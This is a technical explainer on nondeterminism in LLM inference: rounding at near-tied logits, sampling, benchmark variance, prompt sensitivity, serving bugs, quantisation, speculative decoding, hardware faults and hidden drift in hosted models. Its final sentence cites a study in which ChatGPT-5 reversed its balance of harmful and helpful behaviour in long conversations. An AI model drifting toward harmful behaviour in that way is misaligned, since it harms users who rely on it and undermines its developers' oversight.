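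To find where real texts diverge, Khan and R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, ran the small model Qwen3-0.6B on 150 prompts with greedy decoding in bfloat16, generating up to 128 tokens per prompt. They repeated the runs in three mathematically equivalent ways: in batches of four, with padding before the prompt, and with speculative decoding, in which the system guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks them in one pass. Each method changed the text on 60% to 69% of the prompts. In all 296 changed texts, the gap between the top two tokens' scores was 0.375 or less at the first changed token, although only 10.9% of all positions had such a narrow gap. In 39% of these texts, the two tokens were exactly tied. The median gap over all positions was 3.12, far too wide for rounding to change which token ranked first.

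A flip is unlikely in any single comparison, even when the gap is narrow. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran Qwen2.5-0.5B in float16 and compared 32,640 predictions made alone with the same predictions made in a batch of 32. Only 62 changed, all at gaps below 0.05, and 96% of the predictions with gaps that narrow stayed the same. They then compared number formats on one processor and counted 320 changes in bfloat16, 45 in float16 and none in 32-bit arithmetic. The typical disturbance was eight times as large in bfloat16 as in float16, as expected given that bfloat16 has three fewer binary digits of precision.

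There is also some evidence from intervention. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty fine-tuned a model to widen its gaps, token changes fell by 35%, but accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The flip condition is plain arithmetic and applies to a model of any size, but these experiments used very small models and don't show how often a large model comes near a tie.

Some disturbances are much larger than rounding errors. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a model with an 8-bit KV cache disagreed with the original on about 40% of tokens, and one with 4-bit weights on 42.8%. It suggests that these rates are similar because the gap in mathematics and code is typically only 1 to 3, so once a disturbance reaches that size, the number of changed tokens depends on the distribution of gaps and hardly at all on the source of the disturbance. Two similar percentages are weak evidence for this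 hypothesis. A proper test would vary the size of the disturbance.

### After the first changed token

Two runs process the same text until they first choose different tokens, so up to that point their logits differ only by rounding error. After that, their contexts differ, and the next logits can differ by whole units.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of such a fork. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so it wrote "know". In another run of the same question, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so it wrote "have". The gap between the two words' logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, was 0.125 in the first run and practically zero in the second. This difference of one bfloat16 step was enough to make the two answers diverge.

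Longer texts have more chances to diverge. If each token independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing, a 200-token reply stays identical with probability $0.999^{200}$, or 82%. For 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the probability is about 1 in 22,000. Near ties cluster in some prompts, so changes are not fully independent, but longer texts are still more likely to diverge. Khan and R found that 32% of texts generated with speculative decoding had diverged by token 64 and 60% by token 128.

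How much a fork matters depends on the task. Du and colleagues compared greedy output in bfloat16 and float16 on the same hardware, using six models with 1.1 to 7 billion weights. Between 49% and 100% of the texts differed, depending on the model and the test. Qwen2.5-3B switched between a right and a wrong answer on 19% of school mathematics problems. On programming problems, only 26% of its programs were identical token for token, but 97.6% had the same test result in both formats. A program can still work with different variable names, but one different step in a calculation may carry through to the final number.

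### Accuracy and length on twelve set-ups

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect of such forks on long reasoning. (The 9% and 9,000-token figures in the previous section come from the same paper under another title, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.) They tested two reasoning models, which could write up to 32,768 tokens per question, and two ordinary models limited to 2,048. The five test sets were AIME'24 (30 competition mathematics problems), MATH500 (500 mathematics problems) and programming tasks at three levels of difficulty. Each model answered every set with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, covering all combinations of two types of graphics processor (L40S and A100), two or four processors, and batches of 8, 16 or 32.

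The table gives standard deviations across the 12 set-ups in bfloat16. The figures for length are averages over questions.

| Model | Accuracy, AIME'24 | Length, AIME'24 | Accuracy, MATH500 | Length, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 points | 9,190 tokens | 1.04 points | 2,774 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 points | 9,349 tokens | 1.59 points | 4,015 tokens |
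| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 points | 211 tokens | 0.83 points | 53 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 points | 119 tokens | 0.94 points | 124 tokens |

The "up to 9% variation" in the paper's abstract is thus a standard deviation, and the highest and lowest scores differ by more than that. On the A100 set-ups alone, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 AIME problems, or 37% to 53%. Each AIME problem counts for 3.3 percentage points, so the small test exaggerates the effect. On MATH500, the same model scored between 85.4% and 88.6% on those machines even though its text varied on nearly every question, so a benchmark average can look steady while individual answers change.

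The reasoning models' answers did not consistently diverge earlier. On AIME'24, the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B stayed identical for 46 tokens on average, compared with 82 for Qwen2.5 and 22 for Llama-3.1. The reasoning models differ from the others in that they write thousands of tokens after the answers diverge. Yuan and colleagues also observe that the reasoning models' two most likely next tokens often have nearly equal probabilities. The experiment can't separate the effects of length and near-equal probabilities from each other, or from the effect of the reasoning models' much higher token limit.

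The study also found no safe set-up. Smaller batches disturbed the probabilities slightly more than larger ones, and A100s slightly more than L40S processors. Four L40S processors generally disturbed them more than two, but this pattern was less consistent with A100s. None of these differences produced a clear pattern in accuracy. Because providers charge by the token, the spread in response length means the same question can cost far more on one machine than on another, even when the answer is right.

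### Computing in 32 bits

With 32-bit arithmetic, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave identical answers to all 30 AIME problems on all 12 set-ups. The steps between 32-bit values are about 65,000 times finer than in bfloat16, which makes ties between candidate tokens rare but does not eliminate them. On the hardest programming tasks, 24% of the model's answers still diverged, on average after about 5,800 tokens.

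Yuan and colleagues estimate that full 32-bit inference takes twice the memory and twice the time of bfloat16. Their remedy, LayerCast, uses 34% less memory than full 32-bit inference. It converts each layer's 16-bit weights to 32 bits only when the computation reaches that layer, so only one layer's weights are stored in 32 bits at a time. The multiplications still run in 32 bits, so LayerCast does not remove the extra time. The amount of extra time depends on the hardware and load. Du and colleagues measured 38% more delay for full 32-bit computation on an A10G processor.

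LayerCast solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems on each of six A100 set-ups, as did full 32-bit inference. Bfloat16 solved between 11 and 16, so the extra precision made results more repeatable here with no visible gain in accuracy. On MATH500, fewer than 3.4% of LayerCast's answers diverged.

The flip condition suggests a less demanding remedy, which is to use 32 bits only when the top two logits are close. Du and colleagues recompute the last step of the model, the multiplication that turns its internal state into logits, whenever the gap is below 0.001. The recomputation is needed for about 1% of tokens and adds less than 4% to the delay. On the A10G, it raised the share of texts that matched between bfloat16 and float16 by 22 to 36 percentage points. The benefit disappeared at batch sizes of 8 and above, where errors from earlier layers dominated, so the method would help little on a busy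 server.

Khan and R tried a similar check with speculative decoding. At every narrow gap, their system discarded the guess and computed the token normally, but 58 of 100 texts still differed from the reference, compared with 61 without the check. The normal computation read keys and values that earlier passes had written to the KV cache with different rounding, so two runs could have identical text so far but different cached values when choosing the next token. When Khan and R recomputed the cache for the generated text before computing the token at each narrow gap, no text differed, but the model needed 7.2 passes per token instead of one.

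### Random draws on purpose

Most chat services sample their tokens, which adds variation deliberately. With two candidate tokens and a gap of $g$, the temperature formula reduces to

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}$$

for the probability $p$ of the leading token. Two independent runs pick different tokens with probability $2p(1-p)$.

| Gap | Chance of the leading token at T = 0.35 / 0.7 / 1 | Chance that two runs differ at T = 0.35 / 0.7 / 1 |
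|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 59% / 54% / 53% | 48% / 50% / 50% |
| 1 | 95% / 81% / 73% | 10% / 31% / 39% |
| 3 | 99.98% / 98.6% / 95% | 0.04% / 2.7% / 9% |

Lowering the temperature greatly reduces disagreement between runs when the gap between the top two logits is wide, but hardly at all when it is narrow. At a gap of 3, close to the median that Khan and R measured, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.35 nearly eliminates disagreement. At a gap of one bfloat16 step, two runs still disagree almost half the time. Greedy decoding avoids this sampling randomness by always choosing the token with the highest logit, but rounding can then decide which token that is. Du and colleagues found that scaling up the logits before a greedy choice had no effect, because multiplying both logits by the same number also multiplies the error.

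Sampling causes far more variation than rounding. At a temperature of 0.7 and a gap of 3, two runs differ on 2.7% of tokens, whereas rounding would not change any. Over 200 such tokens, about one pair of runs in 230 would match on every token.

Fixing the random seed removes the draw but not the rounding. The software draws a number between 0 and 1 and takes the leading token if the number is below $p$. If rounding shifts $p$ slightly, the token changes only when the drawn number falls between the old and new values. This is unlikely at any one position, but it can happen at wide gaps too, where greedy decoding would be immune. The results of Yuan and colleagues fit this. With 32-bit arithmetic and 16 sampled answers per problem, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 11.46% on AIME'24 in all six set-ups they tried, which suggests that the random draws were the same each time. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B still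 varied between 53.1% and 56.3%, although its greedy answers had not varied at all. (Another possible cause is that a different batch size changed which random numbers each request received.)

Averaging more samples reduces the variation between set-ups. In bfloat16, the standard deviation of that model's average across the six set-ups fell from 1.7 points with 16 samples per problem to 0.4 with 64. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers average several sampled runs, or use 32-bit arithmetic if they can do only one greedy run.

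### Thirty runs of the same test

Unlike Yuan and colleagues, who changed the machine, *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) repeated the same tests without changing the setup, up to 30 times and mostly through commercial services. It compared ten reasoning strategies, or procedures for using a model, all on the small model GPT-4.1 Nano. The simplest strategy asks once for an answer, others take a vote among several answers, and the most elaborate search through many partial solutions. It separately compared 12 models that answered directly. The six tasks were arithmetic puzzles (Game of 24), university science problems, programming, questions that require combining several documents (HotpotQA), Shakespearean sonnets, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Some combinations of model and task had only 10 or 20 runs.

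Single runs often ranked systems wrongly. On HotpotQA, Potatmitis and colleagues paired the runs of two strategies, ReAct and Fleet of Agents. ReAct alternates reasoning with lookups, while Fleet of Agents runs several attempts in parallel and copies the promising ones. The stronger strategy scored higher in 77% of the pairings, so running each once would fail to show the better one ahead nearly a quarter of the time. Between the models o4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the stronger one scored higher in 88% of pairings. If the scores follow a bell curve, a 77% win rate means the two strategies' averages are about one standard deviation apart, and averaging five runs of each would raise the rate to 95%. The 77% and 88% figures each come from one pair of systems on one task, so they don't give a general error rate for leaderboards.

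Costs also varied, and more expensive runs were not necessarily better. On the arithmetic puzzles, GPT-5 Nano's more expensive runs tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.76 between cost and score.

#### Temperature zero

Potatmitis and colleagues repeated three strategies on three tasks at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7. In seven of the nine combinations of strategy and task, the middle half of the scores was about as widely spread at 0 as at 0.7, and sometimes more widely. This suggests that sampling was not the main cause of the variation, because the scores should then have been closer together at 0. In the other two combinations, the scores never varied because the strategy always succeeded or always failed.

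For one small model, this rules out sampling as a sufficient explanation, but it doesn't identify the cause. Potatmitis and colleagues name batching and other infrastructure effects, expert routing, and randomness in the strategies themselves as candidates. Fleet of Agents, for example, chooses which attempts to copy partly at random, whatever the temperature. These strategies also call the model many times, so a single early difference can change every later call. Once runs have diverged for any reason, their final scores may vary about as much as if the model had been sampling from the start. This would explain why temperature made so little difference, but nobody has tested it here.

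#### Prompts, evaluators and effort

The same researchers then tried other ways to reduce the variation. Clearer prompts and more tolerant answer-parsing software raised the average score of every strategy, including the simplest, which rose from 0.11 to 0.31, but the spread between runs stayed the same.

Search strategies use an evaluator to score partial solutions and decide which to continue, so a noisy score can eliminate the right one. On the arithmetic puzzles, a program can determine exactly whether a partial solution can still reach 24. When Potatmitis and colleagues used this exact check in place of the usual estimate, all three search strategies scored higher and varied less. When two branches have similar scores, a small error decides which one the search keeps, much as a small difference decides between two nearly tied tokens. The result shows that the evaluator matters, but most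 real tasks have no exact check to replace the estimate.

Raising the reasoning effort setting for GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash steadily increased the number of tokens, but it did not improve scores reliably or reduce variation across ten runs. Larger models varied less than smaller models from the same family, but they still varied.

### What the unexplained quarter contains

Potamitis and colleagues also attributed the variance in individual answers' scores first to the task and the system, then to the interaction between them, the question, the combination of system and question, the repeat (which of the 30 runs an answer came from) and the number of tokens. Repeats accounted for only 1.2% of the variance among strategies and 0.6% among models, while 24.8% and 26.7% remained unexplained. The rest of the study indicates that rerunning a test matters, although the small shares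 for repeats, taken alone, seem to suggest otherwise.

The contradiction disappears once it is clear what a repeat term can capture. For one system on one task, the score on question $i$ in run $r$ is

$$y_{ir} = \mu + q_i + r_r + \epsilon_{ir}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average, $q_i$ is how much easier or harder question $i$ is than average, $r_r$ (the repeat term) is a shift that applies to the whole of run $r$, and $\epsilon_{ir}$ is the remainder. A problem at the provider that lowers all the scores in a run appears in $r_r$. If question 7 goes from right to wrong while question 8 goes from wrong to right, the run's average stays the same and the change appears in $\epsilon_{ir}$.

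If a system has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, independently in every run, all of its variance comes from rerunning. But changes in individual answers mostly cancel out in a run's average, so the repeat term accounts for only about 1% of the variance and the residual for the other 99%. A repeat term near 1% can therefore occur even when chance determines whether each answer is correct.

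Most of the unexplained quarter is probably instability of this kind. Potatmitis and colleagues do not say so, and leave the variation within individual questions to future work, but it follows from the order in which they attribute variation. Once each combination of system and question has its own average, the only variation left is between runs of the same system on the same question. By that reasoning, the token and repeat terms also count as instability, which brings the total to about 32% for strategies and 28% for models. Some of this comes from the grading, because another language model, which can also be inconsistent, graded the answers to Humanity's Last Exam.

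If flips were fully independent, tasks with 50 to 100 questions should produce a repeat term of roughly 0.3% to 0.6%. The figure for models fits this estimate, but the figure for strategies is somewhat higher, possibly because something shifts whole runs.

### Why wording and format matter

A paraphrase can change an answer by the same mechanism, but it can alter every later logit by far more than a rounding step. Suppose the logit for "approved" is 0.4 above the logit for "denied" when Davis asks to return the bottle, but 0.2 below it when the next customer asks to send one back. At temperature 1, the chance of a refund falls from 60% to 45%. Greedy decoding turns this modest difference into opposite decisions, so the first customer always gets the refund and the second never does.

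*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites work from 2021 in which small changes to prompt structure shifted performance by up to 30%, and a 2024 study in which formatting alone shifted it by up to 76 points on some tasks. In the paper's own experiment, changing only the separator between the worked examples that precede a question shifted accuracy by as much as 30 points.

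For accuracy to move by 30 points, at least 30 answers in 100 must change. The change in server load described in the previous section altered only 1% to 3% of final answers and left the average almost unchanged. A new separator disturbs the model more, which explains part of the difference, but the direction of the changes probably matters too. Rounding errors don't systematically favour wrong answers over right ones, so their effects on a test score largely cancel out. A new separator can shift many answers the same way, for example by making the model more likely to choose option A whatever the question. The 2021 work found that calibration, which corrects the output probabilities for such a preference, removed part of the effect, as expected if some of the shift is common to all questions.

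Multiple-choice tests are a simple setting for studying this. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) compares near-identical templates on three such tests. One template asks the model to "answer" the following question and another to "address" it, while others add the word "Question" or a line break. The paper notes that models give the option letters much higher probabilities than other tokens. A change of template therefore matters only if it changes which letter is most probable.

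When the gap is narrow, rounding, sampling or rewording can each change the answer, but a system that withstands one of these may not withstand the others. Potatmitis and colleagues point out that a system can tolerate paraphrases and still be inconsistent across identical calls, or the reverse. A format change that moves a logit by 4 can overturn a gap of 3, even though that gap would have withstood rounding and nearly all sampling at a low temperature. Someone who ran the original prompt a hundred times would see the same answer almost every time and have no warning that a different separator would change it.

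## Faults and unannounced changes in the serving system

Rounding and near ties change answers even when servers work as intended. A fault in the serving system or an unannounced update can change them far more, even though the model name stays the same.

When the shop's application sends Davis's request, it names a model. Several layers lie between that name and the reply:

| Layer | What goes in | What can alter the output | Pattern |
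|---|---|---|---|
| Request routing | The request and the model name | The wrong group of servers, or a redirect to another model | Lasts for the customers or conversations sent there |
| Model version and system prompt | The name, and standing instructions that precede every conversation | New weights behind the name, or edited instructions | Lasts from a certain date, for everyone who uses that product |
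| Number format | The model's weights | Fewer bits per weight | Lasts, and repeats exactly, on the servers that use it |
| KV-cache compression | Stored keys and values | Fewer bits per entry, or discarded entries | Lasts on the servers that use it; the size of the error depends on the conversation |
| Speculative decoding | Guessed tokens | Different rounding, bookkeeping errors, or looser rules for accepting guesses | Looks random, because it varies with the guesses and the batch |
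| Compiler | The serving program's source code | A faulty translation into machine instructions | Lasts until a fix, but may appear only at certain batch sizes |
| Hardware | Instructions and numbers | A defective circuit | Comes and goes, for requests that reach the defective chip |

A permanent fault on one server can look random to a customer whose requests go to a different server each time.

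### Three overlapping bugs in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in routing, server configuration and the compiler. The company runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims for the same quality on all of them. Users began reporting worse answers in early August 2025, but Anthropic could not at first tell these reports from the usual complaints and did not open an investigation until late August.

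Starting on 5 August, the routing bug sent some short Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for an upcoming version of the model with a million-token context. It initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine load-balancing change increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The peak was 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

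About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Misrouting a small share of requests can affect that many users. If each request independently has a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sends 45 has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. But Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so follow-ups to a misrouted request were likely to reach the same wrong server. Some users therefore had persistently worse service while others noticed nothing.

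On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a configuration error on its TPU servers. An optimisation sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context, so a few users who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters. Code written by the models could also contain obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

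#### The compiler bug

The compiler bug's history begins in December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers noticed that their TPU program sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. The program computed probabilities in bfloat16, but Google's compiler, XLA, converted some operations to 32 bits because TPUs run them faster that way. As a result, steps that should have agreed on the highest probability could disagree. For example, bfloat16 stores 0.602 as about 0.6016, so a step that keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 0.602 could reject the token whose probability set that threshold.

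The engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they deployed new sampling code that dealt with the mismatch, and removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer necessary. The workaround had been hiding a fault in the approximate method that the program used to find the most probable tokens quickly. At certain batch sizes and in certain model configurations, this method returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on the debugging tools could make the fault appear or disappear.

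Anthropic confirmed the compiler bug on Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on Opus 3. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the new code there too. It then switched to an exact method and warned that this might slightly alter which tokens near the sampling cut-off were included, so the fix could also change some outputs.

#### Why the tests missed them

The routing bug ran for 30 days before the fix on 4 September, which took another two weeks to reach every platform. The configuration error lasted eight days. The compiler bug lasted about ten days on Haiku 3.5 and longer on Opus 3. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the incident as resolved on 17 September.

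Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and initial trials on small groups of servers did not catch the faults. The company says that its evaluations were noisy and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. It also says that symptoms differed between platforms and that privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints surged on 29 August, nobody connected them to a routine load-balancing change.

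An average score can easily miss such a fault. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, the model normally gets 90% right, and 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers. Even if the fault made all eight affected answers wrong, the score would fall by only about 0.7 points, which is less than its standard error of 0.95 points. An evaluation on a separate test system would not pass through the faulty routing, and Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the production servers.

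The company also says it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Its account is unusually detailed, but outsiders cannot check it, and it gives the share of affected requests only for the routing bug.

### Changes around an unchanged model

Seven months later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced a new round of complaints to the software around the model. Developers' direct requests to the model through its programming interface (API) were unaffected.

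On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long thinking sometimes made the program appear frozen. Users could change the setting, but most kept the default. Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April.

The change of 26 March was meant to save money. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning from the conversation once, since the cached version had already expired. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn of that session. The model continued to edit files and call tools, but with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, and users noticed repetition and odd tool choices. The deletions also meant that requests no longer matched the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some customers used up their allowances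 unusually fast. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Because it affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 words. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. In a broader set of evaluations run later, the instruction lowered results on one evaluation by 3%, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

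Each change affected different users on different dates, so together they looked like a general, erratic decline. Fortune (2026) reported that several customers had cancelled their subscriptions and that some felt the company had dismissed their complaints. Both accounts come from one company, so they don't show how often its competitors have similar faults. System prompts have caused trouble elsewhere too. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which altered instructions reached users of the chatbot Grok on the social network X. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

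### Fewer bits for weights and caches

Quantisation stores numbers in fewer bits to save memory. In a simple version, the software chooses a step size $s$ for a group of weights and replaces each weight $w$ by the nearest multiple of $s$:

$$\hat{w} = s \cdot \mathrm{round}(w/s).$$

The rounding error is at most $s/2$, half the step size. Four bits can represent 16 whole numbers, such as −8 to 7. If the largest weight in the group is 0.7, a step of 0.1 covers the range, and a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. With eight bits, the step can be about 0.0055, and the same weight becomes 0.231. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at four, not counting the step sizes.

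The rounded weights are the same for every request, so quantisation adds no randomness. On a deterministic server, a quantised model gives the same answer each time it receives the same input, though that answer may differ from the original model's. A customer notices variation from quantisation only if the provider switches formats, or runs the original on some servers and the quantised version on others.

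The same method can halve the KV cache from the first section, from 320 to 160 KiB per token. The software rounds each conversation's keys and values as the conversation proceeds, and uses the rounded entries to compute every later token. An error in the stored shop policy can therefore affect the whole conversation about Davis's bottle.

*What Broke & Why* reported token changes for an 8-bit cache and 4-bit weights, but a shop can't work out from them how many of its refund decisions would change. Chauvin and colleagues mention the suspicion that some providers quietly switch to quantised models to save money, but they could not tell from their audit what kind of change it had detected.

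### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a large model (the target) checks guesses that often come from a small, fast model (the draft). The exact procedure leaves the target's probabilities unchanged even if the draft's guesses are poor. *Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference* (Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets, 2026) credits this procedure to Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2023).

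Let $p(x)$ be the probability of token $x$ under the target and $q(x)$ its probability under the draft. The draft proposes $x$ with probability $q(x)$, and the system accepts it with probability $\min(1, p(x)/q(x))$. If it rejects the proposal, it draws a replacement from the tokens that the draft had underrated, in proportion to $\max(0, p(x)-q(x))$. Token $x$ then appears with probability

$$\min(p(x), q(x)) + \max(0, p(x)-q(x)) = p(x).$$

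The first term covers accepted guesses and the second covers replacements. Suppose the target gives "approved" 60% and "denied" 40%, while the draft gives them 80% and 20%. The system accepts three quarters of the "approved" guesses, which account for 60% of all cases, and every "denied" guess, which accounts for 20%. It rejects the guesses in the remaining 20% of cases and replaces them all with "denied", the only word to which the draft gave too little probability. Davis has the same chance of a refund as under ordinary sampling, but her individual reply may differ because the procedure uses its random numbers differently.

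Under greedy decoding, the system keeps guessed tokens as long as each one matches the target model's most probable token. At the first mismatch, it uses the target model's token instead. In exact arithmetic, this always produces the same text as ordinary greedy decoding.

#### Where real systems depart from the theory

Checking several tokens in one pass changes the order of additions. Koziev and colleagues compared greedy decoding with Orthrus, a system with 1.7 billion weights that drafts and checks its own tokens, on 1,190 prompts. With up to 128 new tokens per reply, the two methods produced identical texts on 45% of prompts in bfloat16, 87% in float16 and 100% in 32-bit arithmetic. Since only the precision changed, rounding is almost certainly the cause. The match rate also varied greatly by task. In bfloat16, it was 88% for English grammar corrections but only 11% for English poems,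 which is consistent with divergence starting where several words are almost equally likely. Scores on standard tests did not fall systematically.

Khan and R made speculative and plain decoding agree with little overhead by giving every pass the same width of five tokens, with filler in the unused places. The two methods then matched on all 100 prompts. However, 66 of the 100 texts differed from those of a model that processes one token at a time, so switching to this method would still change many of a provider's answers.

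Programming errors can do more damage than rounding. In batched speculative decoding, the target model may accept four guessed tokens for one request and none for another, so the software must track each request's position separately. *Correctness Forensics for Batch Speculative Decoding* (2025) found published programs that corrupted the text because they got these positions or the matching cache entries wrong. ROUGE, a common score for word overlap between texts, did not reveal the problem. With these errors corrected, 90.8% to 97.3% of outputs matched ordinary decoding exactly.

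Some systems also give up exactness for speed. *SpecPilot* (2026) points out that checking guesses in low precision can change tokens even where one token is clearly the most probable under the target model. Other systems accept guesses that the exact rule would reject. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) compares such rules on Llama-3.1-8B. With one looser rule, accuracy on function calls was 80.5% or 81.5%, depending on the setting, against 80.5% with the exact rule. On another test, the looser rule scored 43.2% at one setting and 37.7% at the other, against 37.3% with the exact rule. None of these scores is below the exact rule's, but the output probabilities no longer match the target model's.

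A faulty implementation of speculative decoding is hard to recognise because rounding can make a sound system fail a test for identical text, while average accuracy can miss a broken one. *SpecPilot* instead tests every token statistically against the standard system. Where its standard speculative system first departed from ordinary decoding, the two tokens' natural-log probabilities differed by at most 0.232, so one token was at most 1.26 times as likely as the other. A much wider gap at the first departure would suggest a bug.

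### When the processor gets the sum wrong

The arithmetic discussed so far was correct to within rounding error, but in silent data corruption, a processor returns a wrong result and the program continues without an error message.

*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 5,000 chips per million in Google's data centres have manufacturing defects that factory tests missed, compared with the 100 to 500 the industry expects. About 1,000 per million silently corrupt data. That rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 across 11 hardware platforms, and the newest platform was not clearly better than the oldest. Google treats these figures as a lower bound because its own tests also miss some defects.

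A defective chip gives wrong results repeatedly but not every time, depending partly on temperature, voltage and the chip's internal state. Google's checks on AI processors known to be defective found a median of 916,000 wrong results per billion hours of checked running time, or one every 45 days. If that median is typical, an operator with ten defective chips among 10,000 could expect one wrong result every four or five days. These measurements come from training, and live service may stress the chips differently. Even so, the error rate is far lower than that of a routing bug that affects 0.8% of requests.

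Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one bit per run in three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights to see how a wrong result affects an answer. Across 13 tasks, average accuracy fell by up to about five points. Because every run had a fault, these losses measure how harmful a fault is once it happens, not the losses customers should expect.

An error's timing mattered most. On yes-or-no questions, an error while the model computed its first token lowered average accuracy from 83.7% to 79.5%, but later errors had no effect because the model had already given its answer. Location also mattered, because later layers can dampen an error in an early layer, but few layers remain to correct an error in the last three or four. On one set of programming tasks, a single wrong calculation lowered the score from 42.4% to 40.2%, while a damaged weight lowered it to 38.2% because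 the model kept using that weight for the rest of the reply. One of the models sometimes switched from English to Chinese after a fault. Anthropic's configuration error had a similar symptom, so an engineer can't tell from stray foreign text whether to suspect the chip or the software.

Hardware defects often flip more than one bit at a time. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated faulty circuits in a data-centre GPU and found that fewer than 40% of bit-flip events involved only one bit. Only 1.01% of the corrupted results were infinite or not a number, which programs can easily check for, and nearly all the rest would pass as ordinary numbers.

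Huang and colleagues suggest generating the first token twice and comparing the results. This would catch a temporary error in a calculation, but a damaged weight would probably produce the same wrong token both times.

### Drift behind a fixed model name

Public debate about changing models goes back to 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts that they found large changes on several tasks. When they asked the same version twice, its answers differed in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases, which gives a baseline for judging the changes between versions.

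A lower score in such a comparison may reflect changed behaviour rather than lost ability. For example, if a new version puts formatting marks around its programs, a grader that runs the reply unedited will report a failure even if the program itself is as good as before. The distinction doesn't matter to a business whose software breaks, but it does matter to anyone who claims that the model has become less capable. Chauvin and colleagues also point out that the versions in the 2023 study were openly different, so the study did not show hidden changes behind one version's name.

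Their own audit looked for hidden changes. For more than four months in 2025, they sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 hosted models from 10 providers and recorded the probabilities of the first token of each reply. These probabilities always fluctuate a little, so the researchers flagged only shifts far outside a model's usual range. They found 37 suspected changes, about 0.9 per model per year of observation. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. OpenAI's 19 models showed none, though about six would be expected at the average rate.

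No provider confirmed a specific change. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details, though one of those said it makes changes regularly. The method can detect a single step of further training, so a flagged change may be too small for customers to notice. It works only with services that reveal token probabilities.

The follow-up method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) needs only the text of the replies. It uses prompts for which two first tokens are practically tied, so that even a slight change in the model makes it output the same one every time. Of 53 hosted models, most of them cheap, eight changed within 23 days. One of these changes is independently confirmed by the public change log of the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14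 billion.

Such tests can also flag a model that has not changed. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao (2026) studied companies that resell access to other firms' models and found that altered settings alone could make an unchanged model fail the test.

Dated model names are supposed to prevent drift, and there is little evidence that they sometimes fail. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) repeated a May 2026 experiment on gpt-4o-2024-08-06 in June. A measure of how an evaluating model influences an agent's preferences fell from an average of 1.18 in May to exactly zero in all eight June runs. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation, but OpenAI has not confirmed one, and a fault in the experiment's software could also produce the zeros. Chauvin and colleagues had found no change in the same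 model between June and December 2025.

An undated model name doesn't guarantee a fixed version, because the provider can point it to a newer one at any time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study in which ChatGPT-5, tested twice in two months under the same name, reversed its balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations.

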